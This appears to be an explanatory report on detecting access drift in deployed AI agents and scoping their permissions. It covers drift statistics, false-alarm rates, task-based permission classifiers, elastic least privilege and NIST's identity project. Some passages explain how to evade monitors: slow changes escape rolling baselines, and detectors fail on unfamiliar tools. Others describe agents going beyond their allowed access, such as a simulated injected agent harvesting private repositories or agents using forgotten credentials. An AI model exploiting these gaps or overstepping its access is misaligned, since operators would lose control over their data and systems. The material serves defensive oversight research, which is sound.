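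Even if the agent's habits stayed exactly the same, two samples of 100 calls would differ by chance, with an average distance of about 0.09. With 10,000 calls in each sample, the average would be about 0.009. A distance of 0.20 is therefore convincing evidence of change for a busy agent, but much weaker evidence for one that makes a few dozen calls a week. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running the same scenarios repeatedly to establish how much an agent's behaviour normally varies, then treating only larger departures as drift.

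*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) measures changes in tool use with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It divides each tool's later share of use by its earlier share, so it becomes infinite when the agent uses a tool for the first time, unless the operator adjusts the earlier share of zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both periods with their average. In the invoice example, it is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitoring framework MI9 applies it to agents' tool use.

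All these distances compare totals, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. A statistic from Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed language-model systems, compares individual requests instead. It is meant for updates. The operator keeps a fixed set of requests, runs the old and new versions on each, and records the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person:

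D = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes

Suppose the invoice company replays 200 old invoices after a model update. The new version pays 10 that the old one sent to the reviewer, and sends the reviewer 10 that the old one paid. The shares paid and sent to the reviewer are unchanged, so the total variation distance is zero, but D, the share of invoices whose type of outcome changed, is 20/200, or 0.10. Someone can then read those 20 cases. Abbas and colleagues point out that a change may be an improvement, and that D doesn't count differences within one type of outcome, such as paying the wrong amount. Their paper is conceptual, and they don't test D on data.

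### Adding up small changes

An agent may reach a few more new resources each week without any one week looking unusual. A cumulative sum, a method that Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, traces to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, is designed for this situation. The operator keeps a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Here x is the number of first-seen resources that week, meaning those the agent had never used before. The allowance k is the number of first-seen resources to tolerate each week. If one a week is normal and the company wants to notice a rise to two, 1.5 is a sensible value for k. The total S grows in weeks when x is above k and shrinks in weeks when x is below it, but it never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later rise. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, here 4.

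| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-seen resources (x) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| x − k | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Running total (S) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes in week 6. The total was last at zero in week 2, so the rise probably began in week 3, and an engineer can start reading the log there.

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. If new resources normally arrive independently at an average of one a week, the time between false alarms can be calculated:

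| Rule | Alarm in this example | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Running total above 4 | Week 6 | About 184 weeks |
| Running total above 3 | Week 5 | About 80 weeks |
| Four or more new resources in a single week | Week 6 | About 53 weeks |

Lowering the threshold to 3 detects this change a week earlier, but raises a false alarm about every year and a half instead of every three and a half years. The single-week rule detects the change at the same time as the original cumulative sum, but raises more than three times as many false alarms.

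These intervals depend on the assumption that new resources arrive independently. A single new task may lead the agent to five new resources at once, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in practice. Xie argues more generally that a deployed system's interactions depend on one another, because earlier results and users' reactions shape later requests. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) criticises classic cumulative-sum methods for often setting thresholds on the assumption that activity before the change followed a known or simple pattern. Its alternative places a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, and repeated wins are evidence of a change. A company without a statistician can instead replay a quiet period from its own logs to see how often the alarm would have sounded.

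Adding up evidence also takes time, and some changes are too fast for it. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested a cumulative sum and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track quantities such as stock or a budget. When the model saw the full conversation, its accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns. The main version of the monitor averaged 20 turns at a time, so most of the decline had already happened by its first reading. In a single conversation, the detectors reliably found only very large drops.

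The signal must also change when something goes wrong. In the same experiment, the model's repeated answers became more similar as its accuracy fell, so an operator who took consistency as a sign of health would have been reassured at the wrong time. The study measured the quality of answers, not access, but an agent's access can also be consistently wrong, as when it opens the same unneeded contract in every case.

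### Fixed and rolling baselines

All of these methods compare current activity with a baseline, a record of normal activity. A fixed baseline covers one period, such as the first month after approval. A rolling baseline always covers the most recent period.

A rolling baseline can fail to detect slow drift. Suppose the share of an agent's calls that go to unforeseen permissions rises from zero by one percentage point a week, and the company wants an alarm when the share exceeds the baseline by more than five points. With a baseline fixed at launch, the alarm sounds in week 6. With a baseline that averages the previous four weeks, the baseline rises along with the share, and the gap never exceeds 2.5 points. The alarm still hasn't sounded after 20 weeks, when a fifth of the agent's calls go to unforeseen permissions.

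A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. The agents stored what they learned, so their behaviour had to change for them to stay accurate. The monitor raised an alarm when a measure of the whole group's behaviour moved too many standard deviations away from the baseline average:

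alarm if |current value − baseline average| > c × baseline standard deviation

A larger c means fewer alarms. When the baseline was fixed early in the simulation, the monitor repeatedly raised alarms even though the agents were only learning. A rolling baseline of 200 steps avoided most of these alarms.

Helm and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a rolling baseline can detect a lasting shift only for a limited time. Once the whole baseline comes from the period after the shift, the monitor raises alarms no more often than if nothing had happened. A cumulative sum has the same weakness if it takes its normal level from recent data. Someone who changes an agent's behaviour slowly enough can therefore also escape a rolling baseline. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every hostile change. Their evidence is theoretical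 and simulated, and the proof assumes independent observations, which they concede does not hold even in their own simulations.

The invoice company can use both baselines. A rolling baseline would reveal sudden changes without constant alarms about gradual growth, while a fixed one from the last approval would show how much the agent's activity has changed in total since then. The company should update the fixed baseline only after someone has reviewed the new activity, because otherwise it becomes a rolling baseline that updates more slowly.

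Neither type can reveal a problem that was present from the start. If the agent had read contracts in its first week, a baseline drawn from its logs would include this as normal behavior, but a comparison with A would still reveal it.

A baseline may also stop working when the agent's model changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict features of an agent's next step, such as the tools it calls, and keeps a running total of its prediction errors. Dubey measured the monitor's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad run than to a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

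When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one small model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, AUROC was 0.527 and 75% of healthy runs set off false alarms. Recalibrating on the new model raised AUROC to 0.885. Dubey planted most of the failures deliberately, so they may be easier to detect than natural ones, but the comparison is still a strong reason to rebuild the baseline after changing an agent's model. Until the baseline is rebuilt, set comparison still works, because a permission outside A is unforeseen whichever model uses it.

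The method for choosing a drift monitor's threshold can change its results. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a drift monitor passed all ten sound agents and flagged all seven that the researchers had altered. Calibrating the threshold another way would have triggered warnings for three of the sound agents.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose the company adds a detector that checks whether each action falls outside the agent's purpose. In about a week the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 5 are outside its purpose. The detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 4 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 3.8% of its alarms are real.

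If b is the share of actions that are out of purpose, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other actions that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Out-of-purpose actions are so rare that even a small error rate on other actions produces far more false alarms than true ones. Reviewing the 104 alarms at five minutes each would take almost nine hours, but the reviewer has only half an hour a day.

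| Version of the detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Catches all five out-of-purpose actions | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Examines only 200 changes to supplier records, 4 of them out of purpose | 3.2 | 2 | 62% |

Catching more of the bad actions barely helps. Reducing false positives helps a lot, and so does limiting the detector to a group of actions in which problems are more common, although the company then needs another way to find the fifth action. Even with the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured for its action classifier, the agent's actions would trigger about 40 false alarms a week.

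*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) credits Axelsson with describing this effect for intrusion detection in 2000 and shows that research on agents often conceals it. The paper examines eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

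They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of runs that a language model generated. Despite its name, the benchmark covers agents hijacked by planted instructions, not access drift. One detector, which used general features of the run and how often the agent used each tool, had an AUROC of 0.879. If half of all runs were attacks, about 80% of its alarms would be real. That share would fall to 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, and to 0.4% at a rate of 0.1%.

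The result also depended on the kind of harmless runs in the test. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alarms were real when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% were real when all of them resembled attacks. A company whose agent often does unusual but legitimate work should expect a share closer to 3.9%. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also gives the share of attacks in the test and describes the harmless runs.

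### Detectors and unfamiliar tools

Many detectors learn from past runs which tools an agent normally calls. Access drift brings in tools that were not in those runs, so a detector may become unreliable just when the operator needs it. Abbasi and colleagues measured this with tool coverage:

tool coverage = calls to tools that appeared in the training data / all calls in the test

They hid the names of more and more tools in the test runs and changed nothing else. The table compares full coverage with no coverage, using thresholds they had fixed on the training data.

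| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | Harmless runs flagged, all known | Harmless runs flagged, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features, such as the length of the run | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| The same features and a count of each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| The same features and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| As above, but trained with some tool names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

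The detector that used the sequence of tools was much better than the one that used only general features when every tool was known, but much worse when none were. Their ranking had begun to reverse by the time about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools.

The detectors had never seen an unknown tool in training, so they could not score one sensibly. This pushed the sequence detector's scores for harmless runs towards "attack". Hiding some tool names during training largely solved this, without reducing accuracy on familiar tools. An operator can ask a vendor whether it trains its detectors this way.

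A burst of alarms after the invoice agent gets a new tool may therefore mean only that the detector doesn't recognise the tool. Set comparison is more useful here because it identifies the new tool exactly and has no training data to go out of date. However, the experiment removed names artificially. A similar test on runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark, did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the first two detectors in the table.

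Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models. All five performed at chance, with AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. When they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself, the scores ranged from 0.741 to 0.996. The best of these mostly recognised fixed phrases that the benchmark uses in its attacks, so even its score is weak evidence of how it would perform in a company.

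One monitor that did carry over was AlignmentCheck, part of a security package called LlamaFirewall. It uses a language model to check the user's request and the agent's actions for signs that the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It needed no training on either benchmark, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was about 0.93 with either of two underlying models. It still raised too many false alarms when attacks are rare. At a 2% attack rate, about 10% of its alarms on AgentDojo would be real with Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share would be 32% on AgentDojo but only 5% on AgentDrift. A company would have to test such a monitor on its own agent's runs before relying on the alarms.

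### Change and harm

A change detector can show that the agent has started reading contracts, but not whether it should. The count of contract reads would be the same whether the agent was settling price disputes or copying confidential terms into an email to another supplier. An agent that had more access than it needed from the start can also cause harm without any change in its behavior.

*MCPShield* (2026) asks a language model to compare a tool server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and rate the drift from 1 to 5. It instructs the model that changes alone are not malicious and that new domains can be benign. The model should give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects.

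A monitor needs information about an agent's purpose to judge its actions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tested this by giving monitors different amounts of background on runs from AgentDojo. The AUROC was 0.843 for a monitor given only the record of a run, 0.897 when the agent's raw instructions and basic details were added, and 0.949 with a structured profile of the agent's purpose, approved workflows and limits. Such a profile is close to a written version of A with reasons attached, so a company that records its assumptions would already have much of the material. The test used planted attacks. A profile written at launch would also go out of date as the agent's work expanded.

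The company can therefore first use set comparison, frequencies and cumulative sums to find changes across the whole log with little computation. A person, or a monitor with a current profile of the agent's purpose, can then examine the cases behind each change. This also reduces the base-rate problem, because the reviewer examines fewer actions and a larger share of them deserve attention.

A change can warrant action even when nobody has found harm. Xie writes that an alarm may lead to recalibration, auditing, human review, a switch to a fallback or suspension of a feature, and that earlier guarantees of reliability may have to be suspended and re-established. For the invoice agent, a modest rise in contract reads might prompt a review the next day, while a first attempt to change a supplier's bank details should stop the payment until someone has checked it.

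### Evidence from deployed agents

No published field trial appears to have tested whether these methods detect changes in real deployed agents' access. The closest studies use real agents to measure something else, or monitor models instead of agents. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* points out that a frequently cited set of 847 drifting workflows, from work by Rath, came from a simulation.

The best evidence from a real deployment concerns the quality of the agent's work. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. The raw scores barely changed because a stricter reviewer joined in May. On the same batches of interviews, his scores were 0.79 standard deviations below his colleague's. After adjusting for this difference,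 Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

A similar error could affect an access log. If the invoice company's software starts recording one type of call as two, the frequencies will change even though the agent's behaviour has not. A change in logging could also hide real drift, just as the stricter reviewer hid real progress. The company should record changes to its logging and, where possible, run the old and new versions together for a while. The study could separate differences between reviewers from changes in the agent only because two reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches.

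The interview agent's quality also moved between the software releases that the firm had recorded. An old evaluation therefore became less informative over time, and the useful life of one is roughly

weeks = (D² − P) / q

where D is the size of change that matters to the firm, P is the uncertainty left just after an evaluation (as a variance) and q is the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. With D set to the largest change they had seen around a release, Zhang and Esposito estimated about five weeks. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden changes, and nothing suggests that access would drift at the same rate as interview quality. But an operator could apply the same reasoning to decide how often to repeat an access review.

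*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting drift in real sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. The detector compares users' prompts with examples of good and bad practice, so it does not examine the agent's access. A language model supplied the test labels, and the paper comes from the company that makes the detector.

Researchers have also monitored live models over longer periods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tracked 53 model services for 23 days, using total variation distance to compare daily samples with earlier ones, and identified lasting changes in 8 services. A change counted only if the distance stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months. Nobody outside the providers knew when a model had changed,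 so the researchers reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and high in absolute terms. These strict criteria avoid many false alarms but probably miss small changes. Operators could use such checks to learn when the model behind an agent has changed and the agent's baseline may need rebuilding.

The invoice company can test each method on its own records. It knows when it granted the two extra permissions, and it can find in the log when the agent first opened a contract. It could replay the six months of logs to measure how many days each method would have taken to raise an alarm after each change, and how many other alarms staff would have had to review. Three known changes are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, but the count of false alarms would be based on six months of ordinary work.

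## Changing permissions as the work changes

An operator that finds an assumption no longer holds can remove the access, approve the new use and redesign the controls around it, or pause the agent. Removing access makes sense if the agent can do its job without it. Pausing makes sense if the next mistake could be hard to undo, or if nobody yet understands the behaviour, as when OpenAI paused its long-running model. But invoices would pile up while the agent was stopped.

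The invoice company has to make this choice for three unforeseen permissions:

| Permission | Cost of removing it | Changes needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier contracts | Price disputes go back to a reviewer who already has 60 requests a day | Limit each case to the contract of the supplier concerned, and show the reviewer the clause the agent relied on |
| Email suppliers | Staff chase missing details themselves | Use fixed wording for routine questions, and have a person approve any email sent after the agent has read a contract |
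| Update supplier records | Staff enter every correction | Exclude bank details, which a person confirms by calling a number already on file |

The permission to update supplier records is the most urgent to change, because money could go to a stranger if a bank detail is wrong. The company could suspend that permission today, let the agent keep working on other cases, and restore the permission once it no longer gives the agent access to bank details.

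The company could respond more quickly by adding all three permissions to the expected set A. The unforeseen share would fall from 43% to zero, and the credential check would stop raising alarms. But the reviewer would still have 30 seconds per request, and no approval rule would cover contracts or emails to suppliers. Going from four permissions to seven raises the number of pairs from 6 to 21, so the company would have accepted 15 new pairs without assessing them, including reading a contract and emailing a supplier. It would again be relying on controls built for a different job.

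Approving a new use therefore involves a small redesign. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, similarly combines delegation policy, system design and oversight in one repeatable workflow.

### Computing permissions for each task

An operator would have fewer standing permissions to revisit if it granted them one task at a time. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a way to do this in four steps:

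1. **Role.** When a task arrives, the program that manages the agent looks up the most that the user's department may ever hold.
2. **Task text.** A classifier reads the user's request and scores how likely the task is to need each permission. Riskier permissions need higher scores.
3. **Policy.** Fixed rules break up dangerous combinations. If the set includes both reading a database and emailing outsiders, for example, a rule removes the email permission, unless the company's policy authorises that department to do both.
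4. **Credentials.** The program issues credentials for the remaining permissions, and the agent starts work.

In symbols,

permissions issued = (role ∩ task prediction) − permissions removed by policy

A request to enter an ordinary invoice might give the invoice agent its four original permissions. A request to settle a disputed price might add permission to read contracts, for that case only. The agent has no contact with the classifier, so it can't argue for more access.

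Noyan also used the method to look for gaps in a policy before any agent was running. A language model wrote 600 requests that staff might make at a fictional software company with six departments. In 46 instances, a request needed a permission that the department's role did not allow. After Noyan revised the policy and the requests together, 3 remained. An operator could do the same before launch to find work that the designers overlooked, although a model that starts from the company's written policy may miss some of the same work.

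### The September 2026 evaluation

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the design on those 600 requests. A language model had labelled each request with the permissions it needed from a set of 15, and the labels largely matched a human review of 60 of the requests. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own machines, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

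| Classifier | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Tasks given a permission they didn't need | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 43% | 33% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% | 0.897 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate because granting an unnecessary permission helps an attacker, while wrongly denying one only stops work.

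To measure how much access the system removed, Noyan gave each permission 1 to 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the points on average. Adding the classifier, with somewhat stricter thresholds, raised the average to 84.4%.

The 84.4% figure counts wrong denials as well as correct ones, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. It also starts from agents that hold all 15 permissions, a worse baseline than ordinary role-based access. The classifier removed 78.3% of the points that remained under roles alone, which is still a large reduction, and most of it was correct. Of the 4.85 points that the average task kept, only about 0.5 were unnecessary.

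The combined system denied a needed permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan's standard for real use, set in advance, required wrong denials in fewer than 10% of tasks and a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. Using a fixed list of approved cases for external email raised precision to 0.94 and cut wrong denials from 21% to 18%, still above the 10% limit. The sample of 100 tasks is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the 23% is roughly 16% to 32%, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure.

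The policy rules had no effect while the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination of permissions. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it, the rules cut the risk points of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission of the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

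The study only compared predicted permissions with the labels, and no agent carried out any of the tasks. All the requests were honest, and the same fictional departments appeared in training and testing. Permissions can't accumulate from one task to the next, which removes one source of access drift. But the design assumes that a task won't grow while the agent works on it, and the classifier can't predict a need that the agent discovers halfway through.

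### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege for that situation in October 2026. Under their proposal, an agent's permissions grow and shrink during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can ask for more within an envelope, the most its owner will allow without a change of policy. A ceiling set by the company's security staff forbids some combinations of permissions. The issuer, a program separate from the agent, enforces all three limits.

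Every permission above the baseline costs the agent part of a budget for each minute it holds it:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w is the power of each extra permission, which Parkinson and colleagues set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests, including refused ones, then falls back over time. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

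s = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)

One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and an external channel, because an agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to leak data. The value of s is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses to grant the third, regardless of how much budget is left.

Suppose the invoice company labels suppliers' emails as untrusted, their contracts as sensitive and outgoing email as an external channel. The agent reads the mailbox as part of its baseline, so s is 1.5 from the start. Opening a contract raises s to 3, and the permission uses 3 units a minute. If the agent then asks to email a supplier, the issuer refuses. It refuses even if the agent has given up access to the contract, because the terms are still in the model's context. The labels last until the session ends and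 the agent's context is discarded. This would stop the agent from combining contract access with outgoing email, a pair of permissions that nobody at the company had assessed.

Permissions for more consequential changes therefore use up the budget faster and expire sooner. In the proposal's example, the agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. The issuer takes a permission back when its time runs out, when the agent releases it, or when the budget reaches zero.

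The agent sees these costs when it chooses its next step, along with the running cost of permissions it isn't using. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent repairing a failing build. Read access costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, asks for write access, makes the repair in another six minutes and releases both permissions, for a total of 93 units. Asking for both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have cost 240.

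In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the rate at which it uses its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It obtains eight repositories, but the budget can't support a ninth, and the ceiling blocks both of its attempts to publish. The budget limits the agent's access to each repository to between 11 and 18 minutes, but the agent could read a great deal in that time. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the budget limits exposure and not harm, so they would put any irreversible action under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

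The baseline can also change. If an agent keeps borrowing a permission, the system suggests that the owner add it permanently. It also suggests removing unused permissions. Parkinson and colleagues treat frequent use as evidence that the agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe to hold all the time, so each suggestion starts a review. They also warn that reasonable additions can add up to excessive access. A manager at the invoice company who accepted every suggestion would again be expanding the list without redesigning anything.

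All of this is a proposal, and nobody has yet reported running the system with a real agent. The two examples come from a short simulation, with numbers chosen to make the behaviour visible. The closest evidence is the test of privilege labels described above, which had no budget. In that test, labels alone delayed one large model's use of broad tools but rarely prevented it. This suggests that showing an agent how much of its budget an action would use will not be enough without a limit that the agent can't ignore.

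### Expiry and withdrawal of credentials

Both designs depend on credentials that stop working when they should. GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. A 20-minute limit on write access would need something more, such as an intermediary program that checks every request or a way to cancel a token early. Cancelling a token also takes time to work, because other systems may have stored it and requests already under way will finish. Parkinson and colleagues note that a working version would have to measure this delay.

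NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, criticises the common practice of giving agents long-lived keys. Anyone who obtains one can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends short-lived tokens that cover a narrow set of actions, and mentions a protocol that ties a token to its rightful holder so a thief can't use it. It also warns that an agent with strict limits may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An operator that withdraws a permission from its agent therefore needs to look for other credentials to the same system.

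The company also has to decide how long a permission should last. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, a vendor's proposal, ties it to a single run, so tomorrow's run of the same job has its own limits. Surapani and colleagues go further and argue for a decision at each tool call. That would let the invoice company refuse the agent access to a contract unrelated to the case in hand, but the company would need a rule that connects contracts to cases. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues identify the main unsolved problems as enforcement during a run and limits on what an agent can combine.

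### Objections to changing permissions automatically

Task descriptions can be vague. "Sort out the dispute" might require the invoice agent to read a contract, email a supplier and correct the ledger, or only one of these. Noyan's classifier withholds risky permissions when the classification is uncertain, so a vague request is likely to leave the agent without a permission it needs. Elastic least privilege suits such requests better, because the agent can start with few permissions and request more as the details of the dispute become clear.

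An attacker may also influence the task description, for example through a document the user pastes into it. Noyan concedes that the classifier would then grant too much access, but argues that the role and the policy rules still limit the damage. However, by Noyan's figures, roles alone leave about 72% of the exposure and the rules remove little of it. Parkinson and colleagues do not rely on the task text. They treat the agent and everything it reads as potentially hostile, and the issuer applies its limits regardless.

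Their guarantees depend instead on correct labels and on every route to a resource going through the issuer. For example, someone could easily label the invoice agent's document-conversion service only as a file reader, although it is also an external channel.

Wrong denials also cause problems for users. If the invoice agent lost a needed permission in 23% of its cases, about 55 cases would stall each day. The true rate could be lower because its cases are more alike than Noyan's test requests. Still, staff with a queue of stalled invoices would be tempted to restore the full accounts role. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases when narrow permissions hold up their work.

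Noyan proposes starting in an observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps all the permissions of its role and the system records each call it would have blocked. The company can use those records to correct the classifier before enforcing its decisions. The agent remains over-privileged in the meantime, so the company needs a deadline for deciding whether to start enforcing. Noyan also argues that finer permissions, such as separate ones for sensitive and ordinary data, would help more than a better classifier. Finer permissions should reduce unnecessary grants, which were concentrated in a few permissions. Wrong denials were spread almost evenly over twelve of the fifteen permissions, so no single fix would remove most of them.

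Letting the agent request more permissions could bring back approval fatigue, which the NIST post compares to an attack in which criminals send someone sign-in prompts until they accept one. Under elastic least privilege, a person sees only the requests that the budget can't support, and the issuer combines them. In the simulated attack, the owner received one request for 22 private repositories while the agent was supposed to be summarising public issues, which would look suspicious to most people. The issuer also writes the explanation from its own records, since a hijacked agent could invent a good excuse. These safeguards are plausible but untested, and combining requests could hide one bad item among 21 good ones. Parkinson and colleagues propose user studies to measure how often owners approve malicious requests.

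The strictest rules can also prevent an agent from doing its job. Parkinson and colleagues count any channel that changes outside systems as part of the forbidden combination. Read literally, this rule might prohibit the invoice agent's original design, which reads suppliers' emails, consults purchase orders that may be confidential and enters payments in the ledger. The company would need an approved exception or a trusted step that passes only checked information to a separate session, and either would be a new control that depends on its own assumptions.

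### NIST's identity and authorization project

Companies would find these schemes easier to adopt if products from different suppliers handled agents' permissions the same way. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began consulting on this in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which was open for comment until 2 April. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to an unpredictable agent, and whether authorization policies can change when an agent's context does, for example when it gains new tools and resources. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data the agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is allowed to see the combined answer. At the invoice company, a clerk who is allowed to see invoices but not contracts could learn a contract's terms by asking the agent why it rejected a price.

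The paper also asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. It lists existing standards that might help, including an access control standard that lets events trigger policy changes. The project would cover agents inside organisations, where the operator can see and control them, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Its main product would be a practice guide based on working examples built in NIST's laboratories.

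The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has since published a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub and begun taking feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the project now uses "SI", for superintelligence, in place of "AI"). NIST's post on long-lived keys and approval fatigue also draws on the comments, and another post, on the principles of durable agent design, is planned. In November 2026 the demonstration was still only planned, and the centre had not yet issued a draft project description. An operator whose agent has already outgrown its permissions will have to decide what to do before the practice guide exists.
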